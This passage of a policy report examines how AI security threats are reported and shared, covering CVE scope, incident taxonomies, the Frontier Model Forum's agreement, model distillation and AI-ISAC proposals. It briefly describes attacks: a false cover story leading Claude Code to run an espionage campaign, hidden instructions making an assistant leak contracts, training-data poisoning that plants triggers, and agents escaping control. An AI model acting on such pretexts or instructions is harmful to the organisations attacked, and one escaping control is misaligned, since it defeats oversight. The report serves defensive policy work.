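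NVIDIA argues that a CVE number for an individual model usually has the wrong scope, because the vulnerabilities are in the frameworks and applications that use the model. NVIDIA publishes models, so this approach would spare it some CVE entries, but it also makes software frameworks, which would receive more. The argument is good for most data leaks, because an application's maker can close the route by which data escapes, and customers usually know which applications they have but not always which models those applications use.

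This approach hides common causes. If twelve products leak because of the same model, they may receive twelve CVE entries with nothing to connect them, and the maker of another product that uses the model will find no entry that mentions its product. A public list of known model behaviors and the products that depend on each model would make the connection visible. Entries would not need to include a fix or an exact version. MITRE or the CVE Program could keep the list, but developers and product makers would have to supply the information.

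The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* mention a need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses (general types of error) and exploits (ways of using a flaw). Board members also liked the idea of publishing case studies. Such guidance would help with AI-related entries, which are no longer rare. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a group of AI agents to sort entries published since 2021, separating flaws in the supply chain behind AI products, which often resemble other software flaws, from attacks on the AI itself.

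The CVE Program's 2026 AI pilot and forum address a different problem, ordinary software flaws that AI discovers. Developers could take part in both without reporting any flaws in their own models. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let frontier developers assign CVE numbers to the flaws they find, because they may find them faster than the existing process can handle. More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026).

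### Describing an incident

Even if the model's weakness never gets a number, the firm can still report the leak the weakness caused. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed proposal for such reports in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*. They asked twelve specialists what a report on an AI security incident should contain, compared the answers with existing databases, and tested drafts on real cases. ETSI, a European standards body, chose their proposal as the basis for a standard.

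Their taxonomy records vulnerabilities and incidents separately and links them, since one vulnerability can cause several incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The table applies both this taxonomy and MITRE's scheme to the engineering firm. The MITRE entries follow the categories that Colter and colleagues list and draw on Bieringer and colleagues' comparison of the two schemes.

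| Detail | What the engineering firm could write | Bieringer and colleagues | MITRE's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Only the name of the assistant | Yes | Yes, among the affected AI components |
| Intended use | Summarizing shared documents | Yes | In less detail |
| Source of the data, weights and code | Unknown | Yes | In less detail |
| Attacker | Unknown, apart from a server address | Intent only | Yes |
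| How the firm detected the attack | A filter blocked the second attempt | No separate field | Yes |
| Defenses in place | A network filter, which did not stop the first leak | Yes | In less detail |
| Harm | Clients' contracts leaked | Yes | Affected system and users |
| Risk to other systems | Likely for assistants that read outside documents and load images | Yes | Not listed |
| Remedy | Block images from unknown addresses | No separate field | Not listed |

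The firm cannot answer some of the most important questions. The assistant's maker may know which model the assistant uses, where the model came from and what standing instructions it received, but did not see the leak. A complete report therefore needs information from both companies, and a form cannot make them cooperate. Bieringer and colleagues' taxonomy has no separate field for the remedy, which other firms could use immediately, so the firm would have to put it under additional comments.

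Early reviewers complained that the taxonomy was bureaucratic and included details that the person reporting might not know or want to reveal. Bieringer and colleagues accept that a subset of the fields may be enough in some cases, but have not settled which should be mandatory. A center that wants warnings within hours would probably do best with a short first report and a fuller one later.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the fields. Bieringer and colleagues require both an effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and harm to people, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The leaked contracts probably qualify, but the colleague's blocked request does not because nothing leaked. The firm could therefore record the weakness but not the near miss.

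They also want a record of the attacker's malicious intent, to confirm that an event is a security incident. A model that misbehaves with no attacker involved would not count. The taxonomy does not yet cover AI agents or the use of AI to attack others, so it excludes the intrusion at Hugging Face for both reasons. In early 2026, Bieringer and colleagues were consulting another 20 experts on how to add agents.

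The taxonomy did reasonably well in a small test of consistency. Three of its developers independently labeled five incidents, and their agreement averaged 0.71 on the Jaccard index, where 1 is perfect agreement. The index divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, so Bieringer and colleagues recommend using language models to assist people with this work but not to replace them.

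Five incidents is a very small sample, and people who had helped design the form were bound to find it clearer than a security team would during an emergency. They disagreed most about the type of harm, but also about whether an incident could affect other AI systems, which determines who should be warned.

Bieringer and colleagues also surveyed nine existing databases in July 2026. The largest, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, had more than 16,600 entries drawn from published sources such as news reports. Only one of the nine used anonymous reports, and it had 32 entries. Public databases are good for studying known failures, but the engineering firm's leak would appear in one only if someone made it public. Information that organizations will share only in confidence was still scarce in 2026, four years after the workshop identified the shortage.

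Bieringer and colleagues call for a governing body similar to the authorities that assign CVE numbers, because they think a standard form will not be enough. As reports increase, someone has to review them and give each incident a unique label.

### Is adaptation enough?

Supporters of adapting existing institutions have considerable evidence. Within a few years, MITRE gave security teams a common vocabulary for describing attacks on AI, put it in a format their software can read, and set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of this required a new law or agency. The CVE process has also handled several dangerous leaks from AI assistants, though the underlying models still have weaknesses.

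Some problems thought to be peculiar to AI also occur in other technology. Musser and colleagues observed that administrators often leave systems running with known flaws because repairs are difficult, and that software supply chains can also make it hard to say who owns a product. Security teams limit the damage from unrepaired flaws, as the engineering firm does when it blocks unknown images. A separate process for AI could make matters worse, because many real attacks combine an AI weakness with an ordinary one, and the victim would have to decide which process to use.

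Most of this adaptation, however, has improved how organizations describe threats, and much less has improved how they pass warnings on. MITRE did create a new way to share incidents, but it did so by setting up a new forum with its own rules for joining, so the forum's success would not show that existing bodies can do the job unaided. Better descriptions also do little to get information from a company that has decided to keep quiet. Workshop participants thought companies had strong reasons not to disclose AI flaws because the flaws attracted so much attention, and Musser and colleagues warned that some companies might prefer not to look for them at all.

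The reply is persuasive for flaws in models and for failures with no attacker, which fall outside the usual definitions and often outside the 2015 Act. It is weaker for leaks through a particular product, where existing procedures already work if people use them. That makes a completely separate system for AI hard to justify. The existing system mainly lacks a way to tell every company that builds on a model what its developer, or another customer, has learned about that model. Usually only the developer has a list of those companies, and none of these frameworks requires it to send them anything.

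## Sharing among AI developers, 2023 to 2026

AI developers know much that the catalogs and frameworks lack, because they see how their own models fail and who tries to abuse them. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. One of its tasks was to set up trusted channels for sharing information on AI risks with one another, governments and others. Amazon and Meta joined later. By June 2026, when its executive director testified to Congress, the Forum had six members and had allocated more than $10 million for security research and testing (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*).

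### An agreement among six companies

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information on threats specific to the most advanced models. Experts and lawyers had spent a year working out its scope and legal protections, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In the meantime, the Forum took the simpler step of briefing researchers at the other companies on the main lessons from work that Anthropic and OpenAI had published. Anthropic had described several ways to get around a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had reported on misuse.

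The agreement covers three categories of information. The table's last column compares them with the 2015 Act, based on the same reading of the law used for the seven AI cases.

| Category | The Forum's examples | Does the 2015 Act protect sharing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Prompts that defeat safeguards, poisoned data | Partly |
| Threats | Likely attackers, methods of attack, indicators | Mostly, though copying through outputs is doubtful |
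| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, a model's ability to act on its own | Mostly not |

The agreement's third category is the most unusual because it gives a developer somewhere to report that its next model can help design a pathogen, which no ISAC does. But a contract cannot exempt competitors from antitrust law, so members have the least legal protection for some of their most sensitive exchanges.

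Only member firms receive the information, and the agreement limits what they may do with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security, such as testing models or improving safeguards. A company could use a rival's collection of harmful prompts to train its own model to refuse them, but not to make the model better at programming. The financial center's color labels mainly control who sees a warning, but AI developers also need limits on use because an explanation of how a rival's model failed could help them build a better product.

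Little is public about how the companies use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, improved safety procedures, and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop test data and guidance for handling questions that could serve either research or an attack. In May, it called the first year's results promising and said the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member firms.

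The Frontier Model Forum has not published how many warnings companies sent, how quickly they arrived, which companies sent them, or any example of a flaw that one company fixed because of another's warning. The full text of the agreement isn't public either. A commenter on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion, pointed out that it is therefore impossible to know how the agreement is enforced, "if at all."

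Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of working attack prompts would be as useful to attackers as to developers. But the Forum could publish totals and response times without revealing any prompts. Audits by inspectors general revealed the poor record of CISA's automated exchange. Nobody comparable audits the Forum, so although the evidence shows that its members share information, it doesn't show whether they share their worst news.

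### Threat reports anyone can read

Developers also publish reports on people who misuse their models. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's models, mostly for routine tasks such as research and debugging code. Google and Anthropic now publish similar reports. Meserole's testimony cites a Google report from November 2025 on the first known malicious program that uses an AI model to write parts of its code while it runs. It also cites an Anthropic report about fairly unskilled criminals who used AI to develop ransomware and then sold it.

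These reports reach the hospitals and engineering firms that the Forum leaves out, and they contain some practical information. For example, a program that gets its code from an AI model has to contact that model, so a security team can look for software on its network that connects to an AI service for no good reason.

The best-known report shows the limits of this channel. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that they worked for a security company and were running legitimate tests. The tool then did most of the work of attacking about 30 organizations and got into a few of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations, and worked with the authorities. It published the report in November,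 about two months after detecting the campaign.

The security news site BleepingComputer reported that researchers were skeptical, largely because Anthropic had published no indicators, such as server addresses or file fingerprints, that defenders could search for in their own records. An organization that Anthropic had not contacted therefore could not check whether it had been a target. Outsiders also could not independently confirm how much of the work the AI had done.

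This criticism is fair, although indicators might have helped less than usual. The attackers relied mainly on common open-source tools, which many security products already detect, and server addresses often go out of date within two months. For other developers, the most useful detail was probably the attackers' cover story, because the same lie could work on their models. A hospital would have benefited more from a description of what such an attack looks like in its logs. Anthropic may have given more detail to the authorities and the victims, but other organizations couldn't use it.

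### Copying, where rivals have a common interest

If competing developers share anything, it is likely to be information about outsiders copying their models. If one developer blocks an outsider, the outsider can copy another developer's model instead and may still end up with a model that competes with both developers. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to warn its rivals, which the simpler economic models of sharing leave out.

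The attacks are also hard to recognize from one company's records. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, a number that a busy programmer could easily reach. The pattern becomes visible only when someone connects the accounts, for example through a shared payment method, and some of those accounts may be at another company.

Google and OpenAI had publicly described such copying earlier that month. On February 23, the same day as Anthropic's disclosure, the Frontier Model Forum published *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a guide to the methods. It describes five, most of them aimed at a model's step-by-step reasoning, which companies usually hide from users. Someone copying a model may ask it to solve a difficult problem and show every step, or to correct a flawed solution. Another method is to have the model grade answers and explain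 its grades.

The guide says that all these methods also have innocent uses, which makes copying hard to detect. It names no company and includes no indicators. A small developer could learn from it what copying looks like, but not which of its customers are doing it.

Six weeks later, developers were reportedly sharing more in private. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter as saying the three companies were using the Forum to exchange information to detect attempts to copy models. Anthropic had already passed on indicators from its own case by February.

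But the members apparently went no further than detection. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes Meserole's testimony that members took "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even in discussing how to identify copying, and had not discussed how to counter it. This is compatible with Bloomberg's report, because the companies could tell one another what suspicious traffic looks like and then each decide separately how to respond.

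Developers could share more without exposing customers by exchanging hashed prompts, which CNAS has suggested sharing along with account details, network origins and patterns of behavior. A hash is a short code computed from a text. If two companies compute the same code, they have almost certainly received the same prompt, and neither has to show the other what it says. But changing one word produces a completely different code, so this method detects a copyist only if they send identically worded questions to several developers.

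Private sharing and public accusations do not seem to have ended the copying. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has since said Moonshot copied Fable, a later Anthropic model, to develop its own Kimi K3. At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accusations all come from Moonshot's competitors or the American government.

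The effect of the copying is less clear. Meserole testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that copying had helped reduce the lead to between four and six months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between closed models and those anyone can download was six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in mid-2026. This supports Meserole's claim that the lead has shrunk, but it doesn't show that copying helped shrink it, since foreign developers could also have caught up through their own research.

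Some people trying to copy a model may buy records of other users' conversations with it instead of querying it themselves. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct copying. Developers would have no fraudulent accounts to find, and the companies best placed to notice the sale, such as those that resell access to models or build products on them, are mostly outside the Forum.

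### Is antitrust law really the obstacle?

Developers have reasons to worry about the law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in late 2024. The two agencies can review a specific plan, but this often takes months. Just Security adds that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. (The authors of the article helped shape a bill on the subject through their organization, the Law Reform Institute.)

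The lawyers' concerns are most convincing about joint action. A company can defend against copying by releasing a powerful model only to trusted customers at first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But if several companies have similar models, a copier needs access to only one of them, so the delay works only if all the companies wait. An agreement between competitors to hold back products could be illegal even if its purpose is public safety.

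Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for not sharing simple warnings. The 2015 Act already exempts exchanges about many attacks on AI systems, and the developers were able to write a contract covering threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. Employees' accounts of their lawyers' advice may overstate how much the law matters, because antitrust law is a more respectable reason for keeping quiet than fear of helping a rival.

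Two U.S. senators and two representatives, drawn from both parties, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in July 2026. The bill would exempt companies that share information about certain AI risks, including help with weapons of mass destruction, threats to critical infrastructure, and models that escape human control. It would also let companies agree to delay a model if they first notify the Justice Department. These exemptions would cover much of what the 2015 Act leaves out.

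A summary from the sponsors, the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), says that no protection for AI threat-sharing equivalent to the existing one for cyber threats exists. That is an overstatement, since the 2015 Act probably covers hidden-instruction attacks and stolen accounts. In some ways the new bill is also weaker than the 2015 Act:

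- A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security reasons.
- It would get protection only from antitrust claims, so customers could still sue over a disclosure.
- Copying by China or an entity it owns, controls or directs would count as a risk if it seriously threatened national security. Developers might have to show that a private company such as Moonshot met this description, or argue that the copied model would help someone build a weapon.

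The need for proof could cause the same legal delays the bill is supposed to prevent. Just Security argues that researchers need to contact their counterparts quickly, without a long legal review. But a cautious lawyer would still want to check whether a conversation had any commercial purpose, especially if the researchers also work on products.

Letting developers delay models together is more controversial than letting them share warnings. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The phrase suggests that the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Congress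 could pass the exemption for sharing information without the one for delays. The ban on price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts already applies only to the information-sharing exemption.

Guidance would be a smaller step. In April 2026 the administration promised to help companies coordinate against copying, but the antitrust agencies had issued no guidance on AI security by August. In October, members of both parties proposed having NIST write guidance on copying attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). NIST could explain what to share and how to detect copying, but it can't promise companies that nobody will sue them.

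### What a developer gains by speaking

Legal protection alone would give a developer little reason to report its own failures, because the news helps rivals and may drive customers to them. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says that companies able to coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent" (Office of Senator Banks, 2026), but they would still have these commercial reasons not to report.

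The Forum's May 2026 brief also warns that companies will share less if telling one another about a problem creates a duty to report it to the government. It recommends narrow definitions for mandatory reports and voluntary channels for near misses. Voluntary channels make sense for near misses, because people discuss them more freely when no penalty is involved. However, the Forum's members would have to file the mandatory reports, so they benefit from narrow definitions whether or not these improve safety.

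Publicity, by contrast, gives developers a reason to disclose threats. A report that a company's model ran most of a spying campaign is embarrassing, but it also advertises what the model can do. Anthropic argued in its report that the same abilities make AI important for defense, and that security teams should try it. Reports on copying can also support a developer's case for tighter restrictions on Chinese competitors.

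This probably explains why companies publish so many of these reports for free. It doesn't make the reports false, but it affects what companies choose to publish. A dramatic attack that the company detected and stopped makes a better story than a list of server addresses or an attack the company missed. Readers who judge the danger from these reports will therefore see more of the developers' successes than of their failures.

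Three of the Forum's members may soon create rules for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that the companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, modeled on the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would cover incident reporting, testing and auditors. The companies first wanted federal oversight but gave up on the idea when a draft executive order stalled. Nobody has said what the body could do to a member that hides a safety incident, and without a penalty its rules would do little to reduce the incentive to hide one.

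### Who is left out

SpaceXAI, which develops frontier models, does not belong to the Forum, and neither does any startup or smaller company. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working to include them. Smaller developers may need the warnings most, because they have fewer researchers to find flaws and fewer lawyers to approve conversations with competitors.

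Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, benefit much more from a warning before release than after it. OpenAI can respond to a newly discovered attack by changing the model on its own servers or closing an account, but an open-weight developer can do neither once people have downloaded its model. It also has less information to offer in return, since it can't see how people use their copies. A group of technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance*), but an alliance of that kind would still need the Forum's members to pass on what they know.

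Sharing with Chinese developers is the hardest case. Telling Moonshot how Anthropic detects copying would help it avoid detection, and Meserole notes that companies also lack clear guidance on what export control law lets them share. But Chinese and American developers face some of the same threats. *AI Integrity* describes how a researcher placed malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safeguards, and any developer could have collected it. American users who download a Chinese model also inherit its flaws, so withholding a warning from its developer hurts them too. A public notice about the poisoned repositories would help both countries without revealing how American developers protect their models.

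Companies that build products on the models are in a similar position to the maker of the engineering firm's AI assistant. If one developer tells another about a new kind of hidden instruction, both can improve their models. An independent company that connects one of those models to customers' email may hear nothing, although it could block the leak immediately by restricting what its product can send. It may also be the first to see such an attack, but it has no right to send reports to the Forum or receive them.

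Critical infrastructure operators mostly get general warnings. In August 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft and dozens of others signed an open letter warning of a "limited window" to strengthen defenses against AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and other organizations (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). A hospital can use such a letter to argue for a bigger security budget, but the letter doesn't help it block an attack.

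Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government face especially large risks. He wants to strengthen existing channels, including the Forum and the ISACs, rather than build new ones. He has an interest in this approach because he runs one of those channels, but he is probably right that existing relationships save time. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted wanted trusted sharing across AI developers, other industries and government, and ranked it second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. The Forum's agreement connects only the developers, so a member that wants to warn a water utility has to publish a report, contact the utility directly, or persuade CISA or an ISAC to pass the warning on.

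## Proposals for a new body and the planned AI-ISAC, 2024 to 2026

An AI developer that wants to warn a water utility in confidence has no obvious office to call. In May 2024, a bipartisan group of senators asked congressional committees to consider creating an ISAC for AI to connect AI companies with the federal government. Researchers and officials have since produced several designs for a new body, which differ on who should run it, who should belong to it and what people should report.

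### An office for early warnings

In June 2024 a group of policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. These are abilities of an AI model that could seriously threaten security or public safety, such as the ability to help design a weapon, though some could also help defenders. The people who could act on a danger would hear of it before the public did, as with a software flaw. A government office would serve as the coordinator, receiving reports and passing them to the right agencies.

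One of the proposal's two scenarios concerns an AI tool for biological design. The new version designs viruses that are more likely to work than those from earlier versions. It can also make dangerous designs look so unlike known pathogens that DNA suppliers' screening would miss them. Academic researchers discover this while testing the tool before its release. Their report would go through these steps:

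1. The researchers tell the developer. If the law requires it, the developer reports the finding to the coordinator. If there is no such law and the developer stays silent, the researchers can go to the coordinator themselves through a protected channel for whistleblowers.
2. The report identifies the model and gives the test results, the computing power used in training and any planned precautions. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a rival or a spy could use.
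3. The coordinator's staff confirm that the danger is biological and send the report to a working group under health or defense officials. Every agency in the group receives it at once.
4. The group checks the finding in a military laboratory and works out which pathogens the tool could help produce.
5. Over the following months, officials ask the developer to restrict access to the tool and work with DNA suppliers on better screening. They may also use the tool to develop vaccines.

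None of the existing cyber institutions could handle this report from start to finish. The 2015 Act does not protect it, and a sharing center for banks or software companies has no reason to deal with DNA suppliers. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which came nine months after the proposal, covers such capabilities but applies only to the Forum's members.

How much a warning helps depends on how long others take to catch up. In the scenario, it would take six to twelve months before many more people could build a similar tool. In hacking, closed models' lead over downloadable ones is already near the bottom of that range. If the lead in biology is similar, the five steps would have to happen quickly. It may also be unclear when to send a warning. Several of the experts worried that dangerous abilities would build up gradually, with no single jump big enough to cause alarm.

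The researchers estimated that the office would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to process between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That annual budget is less than MS-ISAC's parent nonprofit was spending to support it in 2025. But the estimate assumes that most reports would come from five to ten companies, and it leaves out the laboratories and specialists that other agencies would need to respond.

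The researchers gave two reasons for preferring a government office to an ISAC. First, ISACs are usually private, while reports on dangerous capabilities affect national security and need strict protection. Second, they feared that an ISAC covering every kind of AI risk would receive too many reports to quickly notice the few pointing to extreme harm. The second reason supports a narrow body, but not necessarily a government one. The researchers accepted a nonprofit as a fallback, since it could start without legislation and might hire more easily. The first reason is stronger, because only the government can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of weapons. But companies warned that information could leak once they shared it, and a government office would have to earn their trust.

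The plan built on an executive order that required developers to report some test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. CISA, one of the suggested homes for the office, has since lost much of its staff. The proposal did recognize that no agency was responsible for models that act on their own. Most other dangers had a natural lead agency, such as the health department for pathogens, but for these models the coordinator would have to lead the response itself. The intrusion at Hugging Face two years after the proposal involved a model acting on its own.

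### The Action Plan's AI-ISAC

The Trump administration chose an ISAC instead. Its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 calls for the Department of Homeland Security to lead one, working with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Cybersecurity Dive points out that this would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry.

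The plan says only that the center should promote sharing "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors," which leaves its membership unclear. *AI Integrity* reads this as covering operators that use AI but not the companies that develop it. Cybersecurity Dive expects AI companies to use the center to exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn everyone else. The second reading fits better with February 2026 remarks by Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, about "supporting this industry." A center without developers would receive reports of leaks from AI assistants but would have no members who could explain or repair the models.

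Andersen's remarks also appear to be the latest detailed account of the center's progress. In Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he described the center as "a pre-decisional memo" that was still circulating. Officials were considering a couple of options and had no launch date. They did not want to duplicate what companies already had, but they wanted a design good enough that the industry would not feel the need to create a parallel group later.

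By early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan, the government had apparently not opened the center. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), the law firm Wiley's guide to new federal, state and private programs, does not mention the center. Meanwhile, the government had started other efforts. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported in July that AI developers and providers of essential services would formally share information on flaws found with AI, which is Gold Eagle's job. In October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026).

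These efforts may have made the AI-ISAC seem less urgent, but neither replaces it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that companies should keep reporting active incidents through channels other than Gold Eagle. A government task force is also not a members' body where companies can warn one another.

Meanwhile, separate groups have begun to appear. EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches* (2025) announces a group at Kennedy Space Center in Florida that already uses the name "AI-ISAC" and has its headquarters at an association of information-sharing organizations. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would be another separate group. If the government's center does open, it may have to persuade companies to leave arrangements they have already joined.

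### A center with 13 members

*AI Integrity* proposes a much smaller AI-ISAC, also under DHS. Its members would be five frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, and four security agencies (the NSA, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence). The companies would send in incident reports, new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns. The agencies would supply profiles of attackers, evidence linking attacks to particular groups, and alerts about operations in progress.

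This exchange could help developers find poisoned training data. *AI Integrity* cites research from Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. If one developer found such documents in a public code repository and told the center where they were, other developers could search their own training data for the same files, which is far easier than looking for 250 unknown documents among billions. An intelligence agency might recognize the accounts that posted the files and find more such files elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum could help with the search but not with identifying the accounts, because none of its members are intelligence agencies.

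The agencies' presence could also make companies less candid. The financial center avoids this risk by keeping regulators out of its sharing channels. None of the four agencies regulates AI companies, but the FBI investigates computer crimes, so a developer whose model has broken into someone else's systems might not want to describe the break-in with the FBI present.

The law would complicate these meetings too. To keep the 2015 Act's protection against lawsuits, a company would usually have to report an attack to CISA before discussing it with the NSA or the FBI, and the protection applies only to information that the Act covers. *AI Integrity* recommends that DHS create an antitrust safe harbor for other information. DHS can write guidance and rules for the center, but only Congress can exempt competitors from antitrust law.

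The proposed membership would include xAI, which is not in the Forum, but exclude smaller developers, companies that build products on the models, and customers. The engineering firm whose assistant leaked its contracts could not join, and neither could the assistant's maker unless it was one of the large companies. The center would therefore need partners to pass its warnings on, and the existing ISACs are the obvious candidates.

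### Could the existing centers do the work?

IT-ISAC thinks existing ISACs already share information about AI threats. It says that it often sends such information to its members and discusses the threats in its technical committee and special interest groups. Other ISACs also follow these threats. The government can already send sensitive intelligence to the ISACs through trusted procedures, so IT-ISAC sees no need to spend money on another organization. It also notes that no one has created a separate ISAC for phishing or custom-made malware.

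If government officials know of a plan to steal a model, they can already tell the developer or an ISAC, and opening a new center would not by itself make them more willing to do so. A new center would also face the costs that led CISA to stop sharing classified indicators with companies in 2024.

The case is weaker on membership and expertise. IT-ISAC does not say which AI developers belong to it, or whether its analysts can tell a poisoned model from a badly trained one. Its examples are of attackers using AI. When the AI system is the target, or acts on its own, the analysts need someone who can examine the model, usually an employee of the developer.

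The table compares how well each arrangement could handle different threats. The verdicts are inferences from the designs, because two of the three arrangements do not exist.

| Threat | Existing ISACs | The 13-member center | The early-warning office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails written by AI | Well suited | Could identify the accounts behind them | Outside its purpose |
| Hidden instructions that make an assistant leak data | Can warn customers, but not explain the model | Can explain the model, but not reach most customers | Outside its purpose |
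| Poisoned training data | Few members train large models | Well suited | Outside its purpose |
| Theft of a model's weights | Can pass on government warnings | Well suited | Outside its purpose |
| A model that can help design a pathogen | Outside their purpose | Not part of the design | Well suited |
| An AI agent that escapes from a test | Can warn likely victims | Can compare incidents among developers | Would lead the response if no other agency did |

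No column in the table covers every row, so the argument over whether to use old bodies or create a new one is partly misplaced. For the second row, an existing center and the developers would have to work together, but they could do so without founding a separate organization. Food and agriculture companies shared threat information in a special interest group inside IT-ISAC for about a decade before they formed their own center in 2023. AI developers could start the same way, with a group that had its own confidentiality rules and a few analysts who understood models. The group would have working links to other industries from the start, and could become independent if it outgrew its host.

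This would still depend on whether the developers are willing to join. They can already talk privately in the Forum, under rules they wrote themselves, so they would need a reason to share the same information with a larger group that includes their customers.

### Making AI a critical sector

Another proposal would give AI companies a formal place in the existing system. In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, urged the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of the sector's cybersecurity. Johnson reports that the proposed sector would include frontier models and their weights, data centers, specialized chips, and the platforms that deliver AI models at scale.

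The nonprofit argues that many essential services depend on a handful of models, so one attack could spread across several industries at once. It chose CISA because the agency already coordinates across departments and handles threats that affect more than one industry. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the report, also worries about physical attacks on the buildings where AI runs. Iranian drones have already struck Amazon data centers.

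Designated sectors can get a range of federal help, often for free. According to Johnson, it includes:

- help with responding to incidents and keeping services running
- cybersecurity software
- access to federal monitoring systems such as Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation
- threat intelligence tailored to the sector, in real time

The last item would help information sharing the most, because it would give officials an ongoing reason to brief AI companies. Large developers can buy their own security software, but not the government's knowledge of foreign spies. Smaller developers might benefit from everything on the list, if a weakened CISA had the staff to provide it.

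Designation would not require AI companies to share information with other companies or change which information the 2015 Act protects. An industry can also have a sharing center without designation, as the space industry does with its ISAC while it is still asking for its own designation. Companies might even see designation as a disadvantage, since it could bring more of them under the 2022 law that requires critical infrastructure operators to report incidents.

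Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, told Johnson that he expects the government to eventually cover at least frontier models, either in a new sector or in an existing one such as information technology. Using an existing sector would be quicker and would make IT-ISAC a natural partner. Hayden also predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. This is plausible because the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War already jointly manage Gold Eagle, and the Commerce Department has CAISI. A company with urgent information could lose hours working out which agency to contact.

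### How specialists ranked the problem

The ranking by Gekker and colleagues gives some idea of how much specialists value better sharing and how hard they think it would be. The researchers interviewed senior experts to define the options, then held a workshop at which 14 people from industry, government and civil society refined and scored them. An option's importance is its average score from the experts.

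Seven more experts judged how difficult each item would be to put into practice. Gekker and colleagues calculated each item's cost-effectiveness from its difficulty, its importance and the amount of work already under way. Their measure of cost includes money, organizational complexity and the effort of coordinating people.

Information sharing ranked second in importance. According to the paper, this is because a few private companies develop the most advanced models but face foreign governments that no company can handle alone. These attackers share tools and coordinate their campaigns, while defenders often work in isolation.

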